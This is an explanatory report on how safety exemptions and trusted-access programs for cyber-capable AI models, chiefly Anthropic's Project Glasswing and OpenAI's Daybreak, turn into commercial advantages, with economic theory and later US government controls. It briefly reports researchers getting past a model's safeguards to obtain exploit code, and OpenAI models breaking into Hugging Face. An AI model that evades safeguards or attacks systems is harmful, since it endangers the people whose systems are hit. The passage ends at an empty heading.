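# How safety exemptions in AI rules become competitive advantages

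## What safety exemptions are and why they can be worth money

A safety exemption is permission, granted for a stated safety purpose, to do something a rule forbids others to do. Such exemptions are common in AI rules and also exist in older fields such as pathogen research and export control. They can be worth money because they give a firm a commercial advantage for as long as its competitors are forbidden to do the same thing.

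In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, could use it for defensive work, as could more than 40 other organizations that Anthropic did not name. The program gave their defenders "a head start", according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, specialize in security products, as do many firms that were not launch partners. Security teams can now apply for three tiers of access, according to a later note to the announcement (Anthropic, 2026). At launch, though, the decision that kept a dangerous tool from attackers also determined which security vendors could use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026),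 competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now comes from access to models as well.

### The main kinds

Both governments and companies can make a safety rule and then exempt some people from it. A government can forbid the export of a chip, for example, and a company can forbid its customers to ask its model about pathogens. Most safety exemptions fall into five kinds.

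| Kind | What others may not do | What the holder may do | Who usually writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Use a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available at the time) before its general release | Use it sooner, for defense or testing | The developer, sometimes together with a government |
| Researcher access | Use functions that the developer blocks for the public, such as detailed help with biology | Use them after vetting | The developer |
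| Legal protection for testers | Attack a system to find its faults, known as red-teaming, without risking a lawsuit or a closed account | Do so under a safe harbor, a promise in law or contract not to punish or sue over conduct that meets stated conditions | Legislatures and developers |
| Research and testing exemptions | Develop or try out a product without meeting the full rules | Work under lighter duties, sometimes in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which selected firms test products under relaxed rules for a limited time | Legislatures and regulators |
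| License exceptions | Export a controlled item without applying for a license | Ship it under a standing permission, if stated conditions hold | Governments |

Developers usually provide early access and researcher access through a trusted access program, which gives vetted users models or model features that the developer withholds from the public. Developers vet users because these capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help a company patch them or help a thief exploit them.

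An exemption's value depends partly on who wrote the rule. A government's rule binds everyone in its territory, and a firm that is denied an exemption usually has some way to object. A company's rule covers only its own product. The company can change it quickly and may not have to explain a rejection, but the rejected applicant can go to another developer if one sells an equally good product. The two kinds of rule can still have similar effects. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Thomas Mosk (2026) compares Anthropic's restriction to an export control because the company's terms bar firms controlled from China and Russia, and so allocate a strategic technology along geopolitical lines.

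### Four sources of advantage

A head start is the time during which the holder of an exemption can do something its rivals cannot. A security vendor that gets a strong model four months early can clean up its own code, learn how to use the model effectively, and train its staff before its competitors get access. Some of that benefit lasts. In this report, carry-over means the commercial benefit a firm gets from what it obtained under a safety exemption. Carry-over is hard to prevent because engineers remember what they learned.

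An exemption can also spare its holder costs that rivals still have, even if it doesn't help the holder reach the market sooner. An exporter with a license exception avoids the legal fees of applying for a license and the expense of storing goods while waiting for a decision. A tester protected by a safe harbor doesn't need to budget for a lawsuit.

An exemption also gives its holder information and access to the rule-maker. Firms inside a program see what the restricted model can do and may learn when the restriction will lift. They are also the obvious firms to consult when the rule-maker revises the terms, and they have a reason to urge caution about admitting more firms. This worry is plausible for any such program, but showing that it happened in a particular one requires documentary evidence.

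Finally, customers may take admission as a sign of quality. A bank choosing between two vendors knows little about either one's code, but it can see which one is on a list of partners. The resulting reputation can last years longer than the head start, even if vendors were chosen for a different reason, such as how many other firms depend on their software.

### Putting a value on an exemption

A rough sum combines these:

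value = (months of head start × extra profit per month) + costs spared − cost of qualifying − cost of the conditions

Suppose a firm gets a restricted model 4 months before its rivals and earns an extra $3 million in each of those months. The exemption spares it $2 million of expense that the rivals bear. Qualifying (audits, paperwork, secure rooms) cost it $1 million, and honoring the conditions costs another $0.5 million. In millions of dollars:

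(4 × 3) + 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 12.5

With these fictitious numbers, the exemption is worth $12.5 million, of which $12 million comes from the four-month head start. If rivals wait only one month, it is worth $3.5 million, and with no head start it is worth $0.5 million.

Extra profit per month is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It is the profit a firm makes beyond what it would have made if its rivals had the same exemption, so it shrinks as more firms get one. Inside information and reputation have no separate terms in the formula because they raise the extra profit or the costs avoided. Where they outlast the head start, the formula understates the total. The total can also be negative. A university laboratory with nothing to sell may face the same qualifying costs and conditions as a firm but earn no money from the exemption, in which case it will probably not apply, even if it has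 good safety reasons to.

### What economists have written about profitable rules

The idea that firms profit from rules is much older than AI. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples is close to a safety exemption. The United States limited oil imports at the time, and the official reason was to ensure enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler estimated that this cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and asked why the industry didn't request cash instead, since it would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion. He answered that new refiners would have entered the industry to share the cash, whereas the government gave the import quotas free to existing refiners. A tariff would have served national defense more cheaply and left the profit with the Treasury.

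The restriction had a public purpose, some firms got permits for free, and the permits' value depended on few firms having them. Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new rivals. The biggest firms don't always do best, however. The smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, which Stigler attributed to the political influence of small firms.

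An anniversary essay in ProMarket says Stigler "overclaims", and its first example is his line about acquired regulation. Readers now associate his article with "regulatory capture", but he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The economist Sam Peltzman's softer view, set out in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), fits safety exemptions better. In his view, a rule can benefit health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. For example, proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators can.

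Stigler's account leaves out the people who want a rule for its own sake. Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules. The title comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors are closed that day. Yandle thought such alliances succeed best where there is a real public concern to address. Sixteen years later, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

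The bootlegger-and-Baptist analogy may be crude, but it is useful against both too much suspicion of a rule's supporters and too much trust in them. A bootlegger's support for Sunday closing is not evidence against it, since the Baptists may be right about drink. In AI, the same company can be both bootlegger and Baptist if it sincerely fears what a model could do and also sells protection against it. The analogy is imperfect because bootleggers profit by breaking the law that binds the bars, while the holder of an exemption has permission.

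How the gain arises in a market is the subject of Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm is better off facing high-cost competitors than low-cost ones, so anything that pushes up a rival's costs can pay even if the rival stays in business. It can pay at once, too, whereas selling below cost to drive a rival out means losing money first. Product standards and government regulations are among the means they list. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Higher costs make the fringe produce less, which lifts the price, and the dominant firm gains if, at unchanged output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. The price rise is

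Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and the fringe respond to price. Take a share of 60 percent, ε of 0.5 and εₛ of 1, again fictitious. A rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by about $4.44. If the same rule added $5 to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm would lose by it. Exempt the firm, and it keeps the whole $4.44 on every unit. Buyers usually lose from this, though Salop and Scheffman allow that they may come out ahead if whatever raised the costs also made the product more desirable, as a safety measure might.

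*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies the argument to restricted AI models. A developer that competes with its own customers gains more from the restriction as either of two quantities rises, provided the other is not zero: the withheld model's lead over the best public one, and the share of paying customers who cannot use it. The gain lasts as long as the developer withholds the model. Besanson cautions that this establishes only a private incentive. If the withheld capability is dangerous, a closed rollout can leave society better off. The analysis also assumes a single developer, which is an important limitation here because a second developer with an equally capable public model would close the gap whatever the first one did. It covers only the developer's gain, not whether the admitted partners profit.

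### Fair rewards and unearned gains

A vendor can legitimately profit from a safety exemption. If it uses a restricted model to find and fix holes in its own product, and then wins customers because the product is safer, its profit rewards the work the exemption was meant to encourage. Gains are unearned when the public would be just as safe without them. This is the case when the vendor uses the same access to build an unrelated feature, wins a contract because the buyer mistook admission to the program for an endorsement, or wins because the program turned away a rival with the same need and the same safeguards.

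Exclusion of a rival is difficult to judge because withholding a dangerous model is meant to exclude people. Besanson would presume a restriction to be a genuine safety measure if the developer publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publishes the technical conditions for wider release, with periodic review. Besanson judged that Anthropic's program met these conditions in April 2026, noting that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which Besanson counts as Anthropic's direct competitors in models. That seems to be weak evidence that Anthropic admitted everyone with a comparable need. The partners included some of Anthropic's competitors and two security specialists that compete with each other, but other security vendors with a comparable need may have been left out.

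### Evidence of an advantage, and evidence of gaming

Arguments about exemptions tend to conflate the claim that the holders ended up better off with the claim that they engaged in strategic qualification. Strategic qualification means that a firm changed its conduct, structure or self-description mainly to obtain the exemption, not to serve the exemption's purpose.

Showing that an exemption gives an advantage requires comparing firms that hold it with similar firms that don't, before and after it began, on a commercial measure such as sales, contracts won or time to market. Mosk's study is a good model of the method. It covers the software flaws that 13 firms with early access to Anthropic's model disclosed between October 2025 and September 2026. Their disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to those of 267 Chinese firms, which could not get the model. Relative to 26 large firms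 outside China that were not members at the launch, nine of them cybersecurity vendors, the rise up to May 2026 was about 40 percent and statistically weaker. The study also found a loss for outside researchers who sell their findings for bounties. One who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, though such researchers moved to other vendors' code rather than leaving the trade.

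This is solid evidence of an edge in security work, but Mosk did not measure profit. Anthropic chose the firms it admitted, so they may differ from the 26 comparison firms in other ways that affect the result. Anthropic also admitted some organizations without naming them. If any of the comparison firms were among these, the measured gap would be too small.

Share prices are a poor measure of what membership was worth to the launch partners. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that soon after the launch, shares in CrowdStrike fell 7.5 percent and those in Palo Alto Networks 3.9 percent. SentinelOne, a security vendor that was not a launch partner, fell 5.4 percent. Announcements from AI companies had been unsettling investors for months, and such general alarm hides any effect of membership on share prices.

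Most evidence of strategic qualification is inside the firm. An email or board paper that gives the exemption as the reason for a change would be nearly conclusive. Without one, timing and labels can provide weaker evidence. A firm might rename a product team a safety laboratory the month after the terms are published and go on doing the same work, several firms might fall just inside a threshold, or a firm might drop a safeguard once it has permission. All of these can have innocent explanations. Even a firm that hires security staff after a program is announced may do so because the announcement made the danger clear, and rule-makers often want exemptions to lead firms to do more safety work. It is easier to tell sincere applicants from pretenders if the conditions are easy for the former to meet and hard for the latter.

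A firm can gain an advantage from an exemption without having qualified for it strategically. Anthropic's launch partners were already among the largest producers of software that other firms depend on, and they could gain a good deal from early access without changing anything to get it. A firm that does reorganize itself to qualify may gain no advantage, since it may never earn back the cost if its rivals get the same model three weeks later.

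## Early access to models that find software vulnerabilities

Anthropic and its rival OpenAI both give vetted defenders security tools that they withhold from the public. In spring 2026, Anthropic picked a short list of organizations to receive them, while OpenAI let people apply. By October, their approaches had become much more similar.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit software flaws, although Anthropic did not train it to hack. According to Mosk, the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit, meaning a way to use the flaw. Anthropic reported in April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD,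 an operating system known for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

Government testers also found that Mythos Preview had a large lead over other models. Mosk reports that it solved 73 percent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran ExploitBench, which tests how well models build working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Anthropic's own public model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, and the Chinese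 model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

Anthropic withheld the model because the company had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. In May it wrote that no other company had them either. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without protection against misuse. Project Glasswing was meant to use that time to fix software vulnerabilities.

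Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. They and the 40 or so unnamed organizations could use the model to secure their own software and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among 50 organizations, that would be up to $2 million each, so the partners got a subsidy as well as a head start. Once the credits ran out, the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, tokens being the short pieces of text that models read and write. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

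The partners had a loose duty to share what they learned with each other, exchanging information and best practices "to the extent they're able". Outsiders depended on Anthropic, which promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. By then, qualifying customers could also request the tools that Anthropic and its partners had built around the model, and Cisco had published the specification for its own evaluation system.

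In that report, published on May 22, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. These are the companies' own counts, and most of the flaws were still secret because publishing them before a fix would help attackers.

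The figures for open-source software are easier to interpret because Anthropic reported numbers for each stage. It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and 6,202 of the flaws found had an estimated severity of high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

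On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. Some were from industries with little representation in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

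OpenAI had started earlier and with a narrower problem, which was that filters meant to stop attackers from finding vulnerabilities in code also stopped the code's owners. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on February 5 in which users who proved their identity would get fewer refusals. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only program. OpenAI set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work, and the first recipients included the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

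A week after the launch of Glasswing, OpenAI widened its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses less security work and can analyze compiled software without the source code. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and businesses could request access through their OpenAI representative, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) drew much the same contrast without naming Anthropic. It promised "clear, objective criteria" and rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

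OpenAI still chose who got its most permissive model. Passing the identity check reduced refusals on existing models, but GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers, and other members could only request it. In May, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

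Since August the program has had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, the newest at the time being GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. The public GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent and the same model under Daybreak Blue with 2.0 percent, so the lower tier adds almost nothing for the most sensitive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0 percent.

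GPT-5.6-Cyber is not consistently more capable than OpenAI's general model. OpenAI found that the general model was better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities in one test, and did better on ExploitBench under standard conditions. A Daybreak Red member largely gets permission, whereas a Glasswing partner got a model well ahead of anything its rivals could use. Permission can still matter a great deal in an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders had been running into high refusal rates across frontier models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio gave the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, its responders could not use frontier models to deal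 with the incident. Goller thought Daybreak Blue would fix that.

### Invitation and published criteria

Anthropic had meanwhile built its own application route, the Cyber Verification Program. The program began in the spring by loosening the safeguards on public models for security professionals. On October 6 Anthropic added its Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

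| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on systems, building exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations only | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

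A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access if it has an industry accreditation or has recently been publicly credited with finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can instead show that it has existed for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. All Red Team Access applicants must also have controls such as background checks and company-managed devices. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

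A firm outside the program is better off with a published list of criteria than waiting for an invitation it may never get, because the list shows what it lacks. Firms could try to game the criteria, but most would be hard to fake. For instance, a firm can get credit for a vulnerability only by finding one, which is the purpose of the program. The security controls are a heavier burden on a five-person firm than on Cisco, but they also make the access harder to steal.

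Anthropic kept a good deal of discretion, since meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. It reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into that tier, while a new applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and needs to do things that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Unless the existing members face the same test, the April invitation will have given them a place they might not have earned under the October rules.

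OpenAI accepts approved individuals for both of its tiers, while Anthropic accepts them only for Defense Access. An independent exploit developer can therefore apply for OpenAI's most permissive models but not for Anthropic's offensive tiers.

Inviting firms is faster than taking applications. A developer that thinks it has a few months can immediately call the makers of the most widely used software, without first writing rules and hiring people to check applications. But it will tend to call the firms it already has in mind.

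### Complaints from those left out

Makers of operational technology, the equipment that controls pumps, turbines and other machinery, seem to have been overlooked in this way. Four people familiar with private discussions described the industry's frustration in Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). One of them said that the people deciding on initial access "weren't thinking in those terms". Iranian-backed hackers had recently disrupted such equipment in several US industries, so the omission mattered. The sources were anonymous, but the expansion in June supports their account, since Anthropic said that the first group had not represented power and water well.

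A former official of the US cybersecurity agency CISA complained in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives and regional hospitals were "entirely unserved" by Glasswing, although they had the most to gain from better defenses. The official added that they have no security teams capable of running such a model. An invitation or a general release therefore wouldn't have helped them much. They need someone else to do the security work, or a product that does it.

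Some experts thought such operators were worrying about the wrong thing. After a US export directive interrupted access to the successor model Mythos 5 in June, BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) summarized their advice to the operational technology industry as "You don't need Mythos". Many public models can find large numbers of flaws, as Anthropic also acknowledged, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. An organization that still has hundreds of known flaws to fix gains little from a tool that finds more.

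Objections from the security industry were mostly predictions about the market. Simulint's *Would Palo Alto Exist in a Glasswing World?* warned that a market in which only a small group gets the best models may gain speed at first but lose adaptability later. The title's question is fair, because today's large security vendors were once small challengers. The technology analyst firm ABI Research expected restricted access to entrench the advantages of big companies, and noted that Glasswing largely left out governments too. Forrester's *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet* predicted that penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, would lose revenue if they kept charging for finding bugs. The model's ability would cause that loss with or without an exemption.

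Independent bounty hunters had a more direct grievance, because the companies whose code they searched had a far better tool than the hunters could get. They responded by moving to other vendors' code. Mosk found that hunters who had worked only on the partners' software reported about two and a half times as many flaws there as they had before the move. Mosk counted flaws, not bounties, so the effect on their incomes is unknown.

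JPMorganChase was the only bank among the Glasswing launch partners, which mattered because the authorities were alarmed by the model. The chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about it, and the Governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Nine days after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participants in the company's own program, including other banks such as Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Five of the 17, including JPMorganChase, were also Glasswing launch partners.

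Every launch partner had its headquarters in the United States. The June expansion reached beyond the country, but the new members' names are secret, so it is hard to tell how far. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them, but Anthropic had not confirmed this. Anthropic's ban on companies controlled from China or Russia stayed in force. The ban predated Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not write it to protect the Glasswing partners, even if they benefited from it.

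### Competitors inside and outside the programs

According to CodiLime, a network engineering company, the largest group of launch partners was network and security vendors, made up of Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Broadcom. Two other partners, Microsoft and Google, also sell security products. Some rivals were not launch partners, including SentinelOne, which competes with CrowdStrike in protecting laptops and servers. SentinelOne went to OpenAI instead, and by May 7 its chief AI officer was praising GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's announcement. This narrowed the gap with the launch partners but did not close it, given the ExploitBench scores.

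Vendors that got in valued their access. BeyondTrust's *Joining Project Glasswing* called the members' advantage "precious, and it is short", though it meant an advantage over attackers. TrendAI (2026), the business security arm of Trend Micro, issued a press release the day after the June expansion. The less exclusive Cyber Verification Program generated similar publicity. TechIntelPro described MIND as the first data-protection company to join. In SecurityBrief US, an executive of the security company ArmorCode explained how verified access would give customers a more accurate picture of their risks. Secure.com published an interview on its own website, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, in which its chief executive said that acceptance was "not a marketing badge".

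This publicity is evidence that vendors expect customers to care about admission. None of it suggests that a firm changed what it did to get in, so it isn't evidence of strategic qualification. Customers could also assume that admission covers more than it does. Under the current rules, approval covers only work on the vendor's own systems. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product that a vendor offers to customers, and doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

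Anthropic may have gained the clearest commercial benefit. It sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests patches, so it competes with security vendors that buy its models. Those scans have run on Mythos 5 since August 21, when versions of other companies' products with the same model were still "coming soon", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Besanson described this incentive, in which a developer gains by withholding a model from customers who are also competitors.

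Anthropic had a safety reason for the arrangement, because a customer who receives only a list of patches can't steer the model toward an attack. But the same reasoning applies to a rival's scanner with the same design. Anthropic accepted this in principle, since it invited other vendors to register interest and now takes applications for such products. Claude Security therefore had its own head start of a few weeks or months. The number of customers it won in that time is not public.

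There is also no published measurement of the contracts, sales or customers that any vendor gained by joining either company's program, and share prices are a poor substitute. CrowdStrike rose 6.2 percent and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5 percent on the day Glasswing launched, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Both had fallen by about as much in late March, on the first news of the model, and both fell again within days of the launch, as CRN reported. Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector* then put the losses over a month at 1.2 percent for CrowdStrike, 2.1 percent for Palo Alto Networks and 4.2 percent for SentinelOne. The two partners lost slightly less than SentinelOne, which was excluded, but a gap of two or three points is well within the ordinary movement of such shares, and an analyst had just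 upgraded CrowdStrike.

### The case for a short delay

The best argument for Glasswing is that its main benefits don't stay with the partners. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including security vendors that Anthropic turned away. A general release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, since Anthropic had no safeguard that would have let it release the model to defenders alone. Attackers have the easier job because they need only one flaw that still works, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and get people to install it. Research that Mosk cites found that even when a vendor knows criminals are already using a flaw, a patch takes a median of 9 days and an average of 34.

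Starting with very large firms also made sense. Access could leak from any organization that has it, so a developer that can admit only 50 should pick those whose code the most people depend on. ABI Research called the restriction practical for this reason, despite its worries about market power. Admitting many more bug finders in April might not have made software much safer, because the people who had to fix the bugs were already overwhelmed.

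Mosk offers some evidence that the head start improved security. The average partner published about 4 flaws a month found by its own staff before the launch and 32 a month afterwards. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms, so the increase was not limited to trivial bugs. The partners took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported. The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share of the partners' disclosed flaws that were exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 percent. Much of that fall may reflect the larger number of disclosures, so it is better evidence that publishing more flaws did no harm than that attacks became rarer.

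The benefit to outsiders also depends on patches that may not exist yet. Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms, while all of the roughly 50 partners together had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The two figures cover different sets of firms, but the size of the gap suggests a large backlog. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes. Until they do, a partner knows about weaknesses in its products that its customers can do nothing about.

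Nobody has done a comparable study of OpenAI's program, so there is no direct evidence on whether its wider access led to more repairs or more misuse. The argument for delay also justifies only part of what the partners received. It supports letting CrowdStrike use the model to check its own code while the public waits. It does not justify excluding a competitor with equally good security and equally widely used software for longer than it takes to vet that competitor.

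## The US government's approval of who may use frontier models

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use the models they withheld from the public, as Anthropic had done with Glasswing. That summer the US government took a growing part in these decisions, first through an executive order and then through export controls and private requests. It published very little about how it chose who could use the models.

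### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", the organizations that receive a frontier model before its general release. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

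A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days and that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. Under another, the order creates no right that a person could enforce in court, so a firm that isn't chosen as a trusted partner has no claim under the order.

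There are good safety reasons for such a scheme. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the scheme's purpose as strengthening cybersecurity and promoting secure innovation. Government testers with a month to examine a model may find a danger that its developer missed, and they can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers that no company has. The government might also choose partners better than a company would. The order directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's critics had complained that it neglected such operators.

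The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer declines to join. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Newsday that the order was "a step in the right direction" but vague about how officials would choose the models and partners.

### The export directive of June 12

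Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals use either model without a license. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

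The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department was using export control law in a new way, to govern the mere use of a model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

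The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests of other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

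If those tests are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have gotten the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

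Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that some partners that already had Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China. Such links would be a better reason to control the list of users than the Amazon report was, but the claim comes from anonymous sources.

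Commercial rivalry doesn't explain the episode well. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the shutdown cost it business too. Two days after the directive, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google, an Anthropic competitor, asked the government to withdraw it. They argued in their letter that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

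### The approved list for Mythos 5

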